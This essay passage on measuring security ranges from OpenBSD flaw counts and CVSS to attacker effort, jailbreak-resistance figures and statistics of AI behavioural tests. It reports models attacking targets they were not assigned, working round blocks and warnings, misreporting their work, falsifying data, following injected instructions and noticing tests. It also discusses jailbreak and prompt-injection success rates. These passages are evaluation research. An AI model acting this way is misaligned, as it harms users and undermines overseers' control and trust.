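The most careful early attempt to learn something from flaw counts was a reply to Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004). Rescorla could not rule out that people find flaws in a given piece of software at a constant rate for years. If they do, finding and patching flaws may hardly reduce the number that remain.

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter tested this on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers make security a priority. They collected 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years and traced each one through old versions of the code to find when it first appeared. Of these, 87 (62 per cent) had been there since the first version in the study. At least 61 per cent of the lines of code in the last version also dated from the first, which suggests that the old code contained so many of the flaws mainly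 because there was so much of it.

Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, and a statistical test for a trend confirmed the decline. Ozment and Schechter then tried seven models from reliability engineering, which predict how failures become rarer as engineers fix faults, and one of them fitted acceptably. Under that model, the rate fell from about one report every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end. People had found an estimated 67.6 per cent of the old flaws, which would leave about 40 still to be found.

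Such an estimate of undiscovered flaws is close to what a buyer wants, but it depends on how hard people searched. Ozment and Schechter say they would need to adjust for the searchers' effort and skill, which flaw reports don't record. If half the searchers had lost interest in the old code, reports would have fallen similarly. Attention probably affected other figures in the study too. Code added in version 2.4 had 33 reported flaws per million lines, nearly four times the figure for the original code. Much of the added code was encryption software, which may have attracted flaw hunters.

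The count also depended on how flaws were grouped. When someone reported several closely related flaws within a few days, the researchers counted them as one. They also counted each bundle of fixes from an outside supplier as one flaw, which they acknowledge may make the system look better than it is.

The decline seems to have lasted. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and 263 flaws, and added 1,630 flaws in Firefox over nine years. They conclude that both programs became more secure with time, though today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code. They also call Firefox more vulnerable because it had almost ten times as many reported flaws per line of code, but this conclusion is weaker. They suggest that Firefox's flaws last for a shorter time because it has a far larger developer community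 and a well-developed bug-tracking system. These advantages would also lead people to report more flaws.

### Grading each flaw

A plain count gives the same weight to a flaw that crashes a calculator and one that opens a bank's database. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is meant to correct this by rating each flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The assessor considers how easy the flaw is to exploit, for example whether an attacker can do it over a network. The assessor also considers the damage to the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, meaning whether an attacker can read its data, alter it or block access to it.

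A formula turns the answers into numbers. In version 3.1 of the standard, a flaw that anyone can easily exploit over a network, without a login or a victim's help, gets 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89 for ease. If it does high damage of all three kinds, it gets 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87 for impact. The sum is 9.76, which the rules round up to 9.8, a "critical" flaw. If a second assessor thinks the victim must first click on something, the last 0.85 in the ease calculation becomes 0.62, the rounded score drops to 8.8, and the flaw is only "high". A company that promises to fix critical flaws within a week might leave this one for a month.

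Assessors often disagree. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder et al., 2024) surveyed 196 people who use CVSS and found that they answered some of its questions inconsistently, even for very common types of flaw. When 59 of them later graded the same flaws again, 68 per cent gave different severity ratings from their earlier ones. Jansen asked in 2009 that competent evaluators agree with each other and with their own earlier judgements, and CVSS seems to meet neither requirement. Most of the participants knew about the system's problems and still found it useful, which is understandable when the alternative is an unsorted list of 100,000 flaws.

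Even if everyone agreed on a flaw's severity score, the score would not measure risk, because the basic score ignores where the software runs. A flaw rated 9.8 gets the same score on a server on the open internet as on one in a locked room with no network cable. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, writes that security teams also need to know which flaws attackers are using, how exposed each machine is and what a break-in would cost the business. Clubic reports that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, dropped its fixed repair deadlines in June 2026. Organisations must now start with flaws that attackers already exploit and with machines reachable from the internet, rather than relying on the CVSS score alone.

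### An agent's permissions, and a flaw with no unit

An AI agent is a model that can act through tools, for instance by sending email, running code or paying bills. Its developer can list those tools much as Manadhata and colleagues listed the parts of a file server. The tools correspond to methods, the web pages and messages the agent reads correspond to channels, and its files and stored notes correspond to data items.

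Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reduces such a list to a count of three properties: whether an agent handles input from untrusted sources, whether it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and whether it can change things or communicate with the outside. Under the rule, an agent with all three should not work without supervision. The rule is a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email. An agent with all three properties could read the attacker's email, look up a customer's records and send them out. An agent with twenty tools for reading public web pages would have a longer list of permissions but nothing private to leak. The rule improves on adding up weights because it accounts for combinations.

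The software that connects a model to its tools can also have ordinary flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google counted 782 flaws disclosed in 2026 in agent orchestration frameworks, the programs that organise an agent's work. These flaws matter because a list of permissions limits an agent only if the surrounding software enforces it. For example, if a bank enforces a $500 limit on an agent's payment card, the agent can't spend more than that with the card, however badly it behaves.

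But the list doesn't describe how the agent tends to behave. If a company replaces one model with another and leaves the tools alone, the list stays the same, even if the new model is much more honest or much less so. The effort term in the formula based on damage and effort also loses its meaning when nobody is attacking, because it stood for the work of gaining access, and the developer has already given the agent its access.

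Permissions and alignment therefore have to be assessed separately, and the better-aligned model may be part of the riskier system. Suppose one model misbehaves on one task in 10,000 and can reach a $2 million payroll account, while another misbehaves on one task in 100 and has the $500 card. If each misbehavior costs the full amount, the expected loss per task is $200 for the first model and $5 for the second.

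Counting a model's flaws is harder than counting its permissions. Howard and colleagues describe vulnerabilities as differences between actual and intended behaviour, and define

Vul = Beh(Actual) − Beh(Intend),

where Beh is the set of everything a system can do. In one of their examples, a program should accept text of up to 512 characters and reject anything longer, but a programmer forgets to check the length. Here the intention is exact. Even so, infinitely many inputs are too long, and engineers speak of one flaw because one missing check explains them all. Ozment and Schechter could date the beginning and end of each OpenBSD flaw because they could point to the lines that caused it and the repair that removed it.

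A trained network has no exact specification of what it should do and no single line of code to repair. Suppose a model falsely tells users that it has finished thirty different kinds of task. That could be one flaw or thirty. If retraining reduces the false claims from 3 per cent of tasks to 1 per cent, it is unclear whether the developer has fixed a flaw or made it rarer. Measuring how often the model misbehaves on stated tasks avoids this difficulty, but it requires running the model rather than inspecting it.

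Search effort also complicates measuring alignment. A developer that tests more kinds of situation will usually find more kinds of misbehaviour, so a longer list in a system card may mean a worse model or a more thorough search. But unlike the people who compile flaw databases, the developer knows how many tests it ran and can publish that number with the results.

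## Experiments on how long attackers need

Letting people attack a system and measuring the hours or dollars they spend is more direct than counting entry points and flaws. The result is on a ratio scale. When Bellovin wrote in 2006 that no metric captures the effort a clever attacker would need, several researchers had already tried to measure it.

### Effort in place of operating time

In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) proposed measuring security by how much effort attackers need to break in, by analogy with mean time to failure in reliability engineering. They thought time would rarely work as the measure, because a system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach. Attackers may also practise on a different machine or bribe an employee, and a bribe's success depends on its size rather than how long it takes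 to offer. Effort therefore has to include money, hours, skill and experience, but they did not say how to combine these.

Let E be the effort that the next breach will take. The security function, R(x) = P(E > x), is the probability that the system withstands an attack of effort x. The mean effort to breach, M, is the average of E. The simplest assumption is that each further hour of attack has the same chance of success, whatever has happened before. In that case R(x) = exp(−x/M). If M is 100 hours, the system has a 61 per cent chance of withstanding a 50-hour attack and a 14 per cent chance of withstanding a 200-hour one.

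An owner who wants the yearly chance of a break-in, which is needed to calculate an expected loss, must also know how much effort attackers will spend in a year. With the same mean of 100 hours, the chance is about 10 per cent if they spend 10 hours and 99 per cent if they spend 500. Littlewood and colleagues left this second quantity out because it depends on the system's surroundings, whereas they wanted to measure the system. (Records of the intervals between real intrusions mix the two.)

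Littlewood and colleagues were unsure whether the chance of success stays constant. Attackers who try their best ideas first will find success less likely as they go on. But attackers also learn from failure. Someone guessing among 1,000 possible passwords has a 1 in 1,000 chance on the first try and, after 900 failures, a 1 in 100 chance on the next. The two tendencies might cancel out, but Littlewood and colleagues had no data on whether they do. They also asked whether unlimited effort always succeeds. If it doesn't, R(x) levels off above zero, and the mean effort to breach is infinite.

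Another question was how to combine the efforts of several attackers. A hundred people who spend two hours each seem unlikely to be as dangerous as one person who spends 200. If the hundred all try the same few well-known tricks, they will achieve little more than one of them would, while a person with 200 hours may have time to invent something new. Adding up the hours would be enough if attackers were alike and independent and their chance of success per hour were constant.

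Littlewood and colleagues suggested settling such questions by experiment, with "tame" attackers whom researchers could observe and interview. They recommended starting with systems of modest security, because only those would be broken into often enough to study. But buyers of the most secure systems probably need such figures most.

### Students as attackers

Some of these researchers were already running a pilot experiment with Tomas Olovsson and Erland Jonsson of Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) reported the experiment that June. *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) described two experiments on how to measure an attacker's effort and reward.

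In a larger analysis, *Security intrusion process* (1997), Jonsson and Olovsson used data from experiments in which undergraduates attacked a distributed system (several computers linked by a network). The researchers continuously recorded data on the students' activities. They proposed that an attack has three phases. In the learning phase, attackers are still learning about the system, and any breach is mostly luck. In the standard attack phase they use familiar methods, and in the innovative attack phase they have to devise new ones.

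*A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (1997) also sets out the three phases. If they are real, the chance of success cannot be constant throughout an attack, because success is unlikely in the first phase. A constant chance is most plausible in the standard phase, when attackers have learned the basics and are working through known methods. A mean based on that phase would still be a poor guide to the innovative phase, where a professional attacking a well-defended system would probably end up.

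These experiments also showed how hard it is to define a unit of effort. McQueen and colleagues, who later used the results, took them to mean that two amateurs working together needed about four hours on average for a break-in. They could not tell whether four hours was the team's total or the time each member spent, which would make the total eight. Their figure for total effort was therefore uncertain by a factor of two, even though the experiments had used a real system and recorded activity.

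### A formula for the number of days

Most owners can't arrange an experiment for each system. McQueen, Boyer and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory therefore tried to calculate the time-to-compromise, the working time an attacker of a given skill level needs to break into a system. In *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (2005), they applied their model to a small industrial control system.

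The model divides attacks into three cases. In the first, the attacker already has an exploit, a ready-made way of using a flaw, that fits one of the known flaws in the component under attack. The probability of this is

P₁ = 1 − exp(−vm/k),

where v is the number of known flaws in the component, m is the number of exploits the attacker has, and k is 9,447, the number of flaws then listed in a public database. McQueen and colleagues set m at 50 for a novice and 450 for an expert. The break-in takes one working day on average.

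In the second case the component has known flaws but the attacker has no exploit for them. The attacker picks a flaw, spends an average of 5.8 days looking for an exploit or writing one, and moves to another flaw if that fails. McQueen and colleagues assume that an expert can exploit any flaw and so needs only one try. A beginner can exploit 30 per cent of flaws and needs about three tries, or 17 days, on a component with 19 flaws.

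In the third case there is no known flaw that the attacker can use, so the attacker must find a new one or wait until somebody else does. New flaws appear every 30.42 days on average, and an exploit takes another 5.8 days. If u is the probability that the attacker can use none of the known flaws, and t₂ and t₃ are the average times in the second and third cases, the expected time in days is

T = P₁ + (1 − P₁)(1 − u)t₂ + (1 − P₁)u t₃.

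The most exposed component of the control system had 19 known flaws that would give an attacker full control. For an expert, P₁ is 1 − exp(−19 × 450/9,447), or 0.60. Since u is zero for an expert, T is 0.60 + 0.40 × 5.8, or 2.9 days. After the manufacturer had improved the system, 11 of these flaws remained. P₁ fell to 0.41 and T rose to 3.8 days. McQueen and colleagues give these times for all four levels of skill:

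| Expected days to break in | 19 known flaws | 11 known flaws | No known flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 55.5 | 79.1 | 193.4 |
| Beginner | 13.2 | 15.2 | 92.0 |
| Intermediate | 6.5 | 7.6 | 45.9 |
| Expert | 2.9 | 3.8 | 21.0 |

A flaw count would have given a much more favourable picture of the improvements. A scanning program found 154 serious holes in the whole system before them and 21 afterwards, a reduction of 86 per cent. But an attacker could still go through the most exposed component, where McQueen and colleagues put the increase in time at only 13 to 30 per cent. (Their own figures for novices show an increase of about 43 per cent.)

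The formula also implies that removing the last known flaw helps far more than removing the earlier ones. Against an expert, reducing the number of flaws from 19 to 11 adds about one day to the time needed, while going from one flaw to none raises it from 5.6 days to 21. This makes sense if an expert can exploit any single flaw, but the result then depends heavily on whether the assessor has missed one.

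Many of the inputs are guesses. One member of the team judged how much skill each of 20 sample flaws required, and the team estimated the numbers of exploits for the higher skill levels by assuming that they grow exponentially with skill. The one-day average is a "somewhat arbitrary" choice between the students' four hours and another writer's "few days". McQueen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had validated the estimates.

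The third case also seems to contain a mathematical error. McQueen and colleagues subtract half of the 30.42 days, reasoning that an attacker will, on average, arrive midway between two discoveries. But the model assumes that flaws appear at random at a constant rate, so an attacker arriving at any moment should expect to wait the full 30.42 days. Subtracting half would be right if flaws appeared at regular intervals. With the full wait, an expert facing no known flaws would need about 36 days instead of 21. A later revision of the model, *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation*, has "mathematical shortcomings" and "methodological shortcomings" among its index terms.

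### What a break would cost

An hour of a student's work differs from an hour of a professional's, but we can compare what they cost. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) proposed measuring a system's "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a flaw in it. The owner can compare this cost with the attacker's likely gain. A system that costs at least $1,000 to break is secure enough to protect $100 from a thief who only wants money, unless the thief can use the same attack on ten or more victims.

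Schechter thought a company could use rewards to show that its product was more secure than a rival's. Suppose it offers money for a flaw in the rival's product and a way to exploit it, and somebody sells it both for $3,000. A criminal could have bought them at the same price, so the rival product's cost to break is at most $3,000. The company then offers $5,000 for every flaw in its own product and repairs each one until the reports stop. Schechter argues that anyone who could find another flaw for less than $5,000 would have claimed the reward, so the cost to break the company's product must be at least $5,000.

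The company can start with a low reward and raise it gradually to avoid overpaying for the first flaws. A tester who can find a flaw cheaply has a reason not to wait for a higher reward, because someone else may report the flaw first.

The upper limit on the rival's product is convincing because somebody has sold a way in. The lower limit is weaker because it relies on nobody having accepted the offer. Flaws may be expensive to find, but it may also be that few skilled people heard of the offer or that they had better-paid work. Flaw counts also depend on an unknown amount of search effort, although a reward at least gives people a known reason to search.

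Schechter also notes that the comparison holds only until the rival repairs the flaw. The company might spend $3,000 on a claim that is out of date within a week. If the rival learns of the exploit, the company will also have paid for the rival's testing. Schechter suggests that a trusted third party could confirm the purchase without revealing the flaw.

### Why the figures go out of date

Time-to-compromise depends on who attacks, what tools they have and when they attack. In McQueen and colleagues' table, a novice needs 19 times as long as an expert when there are 19 known flaws. If an expert had 900 exploits instead of 450, the same formula would give 1.8 days instead of 2.9.

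A single publication can have a much larger effect. If a component has no known flaws, the model's estimate for an expert is 21 days. If somebody then publishes a flaw in it with a working exploit, every attacker who downloads the exploit is in the first case. The expected time falls to one day for experts and novices alike, even though the component's software has not changed. A patch can raise the expected time again, but only on machines whose owners install it.

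AI is quickly changing the tools attackers use. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes an assessment in which OpenAI asked Astra to break into a web browser. Human experts supervised but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours. The investigators then found that the test version lacked some of the browser's normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release.

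These hours are hard to compare with the students' or a professional's because Astra could use up to 64 subagents, which are extra copies of a model working on parts of the task. If all 64 had worked throughout, the first 29 hours would be 1,856 agent-hours. The price of the computing might be a better measure, in line with Schechter's approach, but a price in dollars would also go out of date as computing became cheaper.

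### Hours needed to get round a model's safeguards

AI developers try to stop their models from helping people do harm, for example by training them to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring conversations. A jailbreak is an input that gets around these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of harmful requests. The time needed to find a universal jailbreak is the closest AI equivalent of time-to-compromise.

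The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has experts pose as attackers and measures how long they need to succeed. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025, draws on two years of testing (AI Security Institute, *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, 2025). The report compares two leading systems released six months apart. Getting answers to requests about biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes on the first system and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, on the second.

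This is good evidence that safeguards can improve, but the two times measure different tasks. The expert in the first test found and used a weakness that was already public, while AISI's experts in the second had to develop a new jailbreak. If that jailbreak had already been public, the second test might also have taken minutes. The ratio of 40 reflects what attackers already knew as well as the strength of the safeguards. AISI expects that a novice would have needed far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack.

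The two-system comparison also covers one of the best-defended subjects. AISI found jailbreaks much more easily for many other kinds of harmful request, and simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. Safeguards on open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, are particularly easy to remove. AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, and the jailbreaks in the two-system comparison worked about equally well once the experts had found them.

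A more capable model is not necessarily harder to jailbreak. In data from a public competition, AISI found that a measure of general capability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. It attributes most of the differences to how much work developers put into their defences. A safeguard that takes seven hours to defeat may still discourage a casual user, but AISI's figures don't measure how many people would spend that long.

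### Attempts instead of hours

Developers can also count attempts, which is easier when a program carries out the attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which automated attackers talk with a model and adjust their approach based on its answers. The attackers get n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI plots the pass rate against n and reports that Astra did better than earlier models.

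A pass rate is incomplete without the attacker's budget of attempts, because small risks accumulate. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the model has a 99 per cent chance of withstanding one attempt, a 90 per cent chance of withstanding ten and a 37 per cent chance of withstanding a hundred. After a thousand attempts, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded.

The curve also shows differences that a single rate does not. Suppose 10 per cent of first attempts succeed against each of two models. Against the first, every attempt on every request has a 10 per cent chance of success, so the model withstands ten attempts on only 35 per cent of requests. Against the second, attempts always succeed on a tenth of requests and never on the rest, so the model withstands any number of attempts on 90 per cent of them. The difference between the models raises, for refusals,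 the question about unlimited effort that Littlewood and colleagues left open.

The card gives exact figures for a related test, which measured how well agents resist hidden instructions (prompt injection). Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, used 1,810 attacks from competitions it had held earlier in 2026. The estimated chance of at least one attack succeeding within 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5 per cent for Astra and 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

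By this measure Astra is about a third as easy to attack as Sol, but the ratio would change if the attacker had a different number of attempts. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, those figures would imply success rates of about 0.6 and 2.1 per cent per attempt. An attacker who made 150 attempts would then have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 96 per cent chance against Sol. Real attempts are probably not independent, so these numbers are only illustrative. Even on a ratio scale, "three times as secure" means little without the number of attempts the attacker gets.

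The measured improvement also depends on the attacker. In OpenAI's own tests of prompt injection, which use an automated attacker called GPT-Red, the average rate of successful defence rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent, so the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18. On Gray Swan's attacks, the failure rate per attempt fell by a factor of about 3.5, under the same assumption of independence. The tests differ in several ways, but one likely reason for the difference in results is that OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra.

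### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Many researchers test a defence with a fixed list of attacks that worked on earlier models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) instead tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with attacks adapted to each one. These attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the papers that introduced them had reported attack success rates near zero.

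Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to find out whether the defences could be defeated, not how much effort that took. Their results suggest that most of these defences offer little protection when effort is almost unlimited, but they don't provide a mean effort to breach. A defence that takes every attacker a day of heavy computing to defeat might still be worth having against people with little to gain.

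A fixed list of attacks can also bias a comparison between an old model and a new one. For example, two equally weak models might each be vulnerable to 100 of 1,000 possible attacks, with ten attacks working on both. If a developer builds a test from the 100 attacks that work on the old model, the old model fails all 100 and the new one fails only ten, so the new one looks ten times as strong. A test built from the attacks that work on the new model would give the opposite result.

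The Astra card includes a fixed test of this kind. Attacker models wrote the prompts after being instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so OpenAI says it expects those models to score lower. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. This helps show that Astra has learned more than how to recognise the attacks in its training. But the test is still biased against the earlier models, because that attacker also targeted them.

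OpenAI reports elsewhere that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, while Sol refused 59 per cent. If OpenAI chose those attacks in the same way, the selection explains some of the gap. It is unlikely to explain all of Astra's improvement, since Astra also did better against attackers that adjusted to its answers. Giving fresh attackers the same budget against each model is a much fairer comparison than using attacks that have already worked against one of them.

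### When there is no attacker

None of these measures applies to a model that misbehaves without an attacker. Littlewood and colleagues left accidental breaches to ordinary reliability methods, which are based on operating time. For such a model, one might therefore count the tasks it completes before it first misbehaves.

Tasks are a poor substitute for effort, however, because some put a model under much more strain than others. Littlewood and colleagues mention a similar problem with a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system. Engineers may judge it by how often it fails when needed, because it sits idle for months between uses. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks, and in ten of them it could finish sooner by opening a file it has been told to leave alone. If it opens the file in two of those ten, it has misbehaved in 0.2 per cent of all its tasks but in 20 per cent of the tasks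 where it had a reason to.

Engineers can record each time a reactor's safety system has to act, but nobody has a complete list of the situations that might lead a model to misbehave. Tests of a model's own behavior try to create some of them. There is also no agreed way to say that one situation is twice as tempting as another, the way we can say that one attack lasted twice as long as another.

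Harmful aims that a model acquired in training would be harder still to measure. The nearest case in Littlewood and colleagues' work is a Trojan horse, a harmful function that somebody hides in a system before it goes into use. They point out that triggering it later may take hardly any effort, so the effort to measure is what the attacker spent planting it. If a model picked up harmful aims by accident, nobody would have planted them, so there would be no such effort to measure.

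## Red-team results and behavioural tests

Most companies that pay for an attack on their own systems want a list of weaknesses more than a time, and a penetration test gives them that list. "Red team" is a broader term for people or programs that attack a system, or try to provoke bad behaviour in it, so that its owner learns of the weaknesses before an enemy does. AI developers use both red teams and behavioural evaluations, in which the model may just be doing office work. Herley's asymmetry applies to both. A test can prove that a failure is possible, but it is much harder to say what follows when it finds none.

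### What a break-in proves

A tester who reads a company's payroll file has found one route to it. The company can close that route, but there may be others. If a tester fails, a more skilled tester, or the same tester with another week, might have succeeded. The contract may also have excluded the weakest machine from the test.

An exercise by AISI shows how much a red-team result depends on the tester. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company doing sensitive research, and chose not to plant a way in. Three OpenAI models attacked it. Each started with a connection to the network but no account, and had to recover the scrambled password of an administrator in the research division. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every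 run they completed. The median run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429 in computing, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

If AISI had used only Sol, it could have truthfully reported that a capable AI had attacked the network repeatedly and never got in, even though the network would have been just as weak.

The result also depends on the test conditions. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network for intruders, so the attack was easier than one on a well-run company. But AISI also thinks the models could do better with a bigger budget or a human guiding them. A misconfigured router gave the attackers a better starting position than AISI intended, because it let them pose as machines inside the network. AISI had missed this mistake even though it built the network with a security company, SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security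 Centre helped to review the design. Penetration tests are good at finding mistakes that experts have missed in this way.

### No failures in n trials

A behavioural evaluation usually repeats a test many times, so we can be more exact about what a clean result means. If a model's true chance of failing each task is p, and the tasks are independent, the chance that it completes n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ.

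A high p would make a clean record surprising. By the usual convention, a statistician rejects any value of p that would produce one less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value that remains satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a test of n runs finds no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is about 3 per cent after 100 clean runs and 0.3 per cent after 1,000, though the true rate may be far lower, or zero. A tester who always uses this method will state too low a bound at most one time in 20. This does not mean that there is a 95 per cent chance that the true rate lies below 3/n, a claim that would require an opinion about the rate before the test. If the test finds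 one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n.

By the rule of three, a developer needs 300 runs without a failure to show that a model fails less than once in 100 tasks, and three million to show that it fails less than once in a million. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software for uses such as flying an aircraft, where the target may be one failure in a billion hours. By the same rule, this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 342,000 years on one machine or 342 years on a thousand.

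Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose a tester knows nothing about the failure rate and treats every value as equally likely. If the system then runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it will survive another s hours is t/(t + s). After one year without failure, the system therefore has a 50 per cent chance of surviving another year and about a 1 per cent chance of surviving another hundred years.

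AI developers can test faster than aircraft engineers because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. But their models also do far more work. If people give a model ten million tasks a day, a failure rate of one in a million means ten failures a day. That may be tolerable for clumsy emails but not for attacks on other people's servers.

The rule of three also relies on assumptions that a test of an AI model can easily break. It assumes that the runs are independent, but a developer might reach 3,000 runs by repeating 30 tasks 100 times each. If the model nearly always does the same thing on the same task, the developer has learned about 30 tasks, and the bound is closer to 10 per cent than to 0.1 per cent. The rule also assumes that the grader notices every failure. If the grader misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. Finally, the bound applies only while the model, its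 tools and its instructions stay as they were in the test.

The most important assumption is that the test resembles real use. Suppose a model completes 3,000 varied office tasks without a failure, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1 per cent, but 5 per cent of its real work is managing servers, which the test left out. The model could fail every server task, so the bound on its overall failure rate is about 5.1 per cent, and testing it on more office tasks could not lower that below 5 per cent.

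### Astra and Sol in OpenAI's tests

Among OpenAI's tests, Astra and Sol differed most on one with planted targets. OpenAI designed it after July 2026, when AI agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test uses ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems in which a model must break into a given target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI chose some of the hardest problems and put a second flag in the equipment around the test, which the model had no permission to attack. Reaching the second flag took about as much work as solving one of the easier problems. A well-aligned model should leave it alone, however often its legitimate attempts fail.

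At the highest reasoning effort setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets in 55.4 per cent of runs, and Astra did so in none. Astra solved the assigned problem in 1.3 per cent of runs. Both models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for customers.

The upper bound on Astra's rate depends on the number of runs, for which the percentages imply a minimum. A success rate of 1.3 per cent requires at least 75 runs, since one success in 74 would round to 1.4. OpenAI also reports that Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2 per cent of cases on this test, which implies about 400 runs or more, perhaps at several levels of effort. If none of the runs contained an attack, the bound is 4 per cent for 75 runs and 0.75 per cent for 400. Both figures assume independent runs, but the test had only two planted services. Six days after the launch, OpenAI updated the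 system card to say more about such limits. According to the card, the absence of attacks in this test "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary" in actual use.

Two other tests begin just after the model meets an obstacle. In one of them, a second model called Auto-review has blocked a command as unsafe and told the model not to try anything similar. OpenAI found that Sol tried to get round the block in 5 per cent of runs, mostly by retrying much the same command, and that Astra never did. In the other, called Respecting Warnings, the obstacle is something like an "access denied" error. Sol worked around it in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. OpenAI wrote both tests after Astra had finished training, so Astra can't have been trained on them.

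Astra's failure rate is zero on the test with an explicit order not to try again and 19 per cent on Respecting Warnings, although the two tests look alike. The order leaves little room for interpretation, but an error message does not always mean that the user would object to another route. Most of the situations in Respecting Warnings are also low-stakes.

The 19 per cent figure is probably a poor estimate of what happens in use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published on 3 November, that compared how six models behaved in the Respecting Warnings test with how they behaved in similar situations recorded in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six respected warnings less often in the test than in real work, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, which is the opposite of the usual worry that models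 behave better when tested. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match the situations only approximately.

OpenAI also tested the models in simulated offices with email, messaging, web browsing and sales software. The instructions were ambiguous, the permissions were complicated and some files were easy to confuse, but every task could be completed safely. Sol caused a bad outcome, such as a data leak or an unauthorised payment, in 18.8 per cent of cases and Astra in 3.4 per cent.

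These figures come from models without OpenAI's confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to stop and ask the user for approval. Users get the policy by default. With it, Sol's rate fell to 8.0 per cent and Astra's to 3.0 per cent, so Astra's advantage shrank from a factor of 5.5 to 2.7. Most of Sol's improvement seems to have come from asking before paying, since its rate of unauthorised transactions dropped from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent. Astra's rate of leaking data hardly changed, from 4.3 to 4.5 per cent. Astra disrupted services in 0.3 per cent of cases with the policy and in none without it, which may well be chance, but a zero in one set of runs doesn't guarantee a zero in the next.

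Sol also did worse than Astra in OpenAI's honesty tests. In coding tasks chosen to elicit misreporting of the model's own work, Sol made misleading claims four times as often. When a task needed a search tool that was not working, Sol left the problem unmentioned ten times as often as Astra. Another test gave the models a message board full of improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. Sol followed them in 52 per cent of runs and Astra in none, although Astra engaged with the board in 27 per cent. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to elicit such behaviour, so the 52 per cent does not indicate how often Sol would follow improper instructions in ordinary browsing.

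Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. In a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17 per cent), while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo then ran the task 20,000 more times with prompts explaining that inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, and Astra falsified nothing. Because the number of runs was published, the rule of three can be used to calculate an upper bound on the falsification rate. At 95 per cent confidence, that bound is 0.015 per cent, less than a tenth of the rate without the explanation.

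This is an impressively low figure for one task with one added explanation. But according to OpenAI's card, Apollo does not regard such low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because testing time was short and Astra's outputs often mentioned that it was in a test. The bound covers only the uncertainty from a limited number of runs. Apollo questions whether the runs resemble real use, and another 20,000 runs would not have settled that.

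### Attacks on targets nobody assigned

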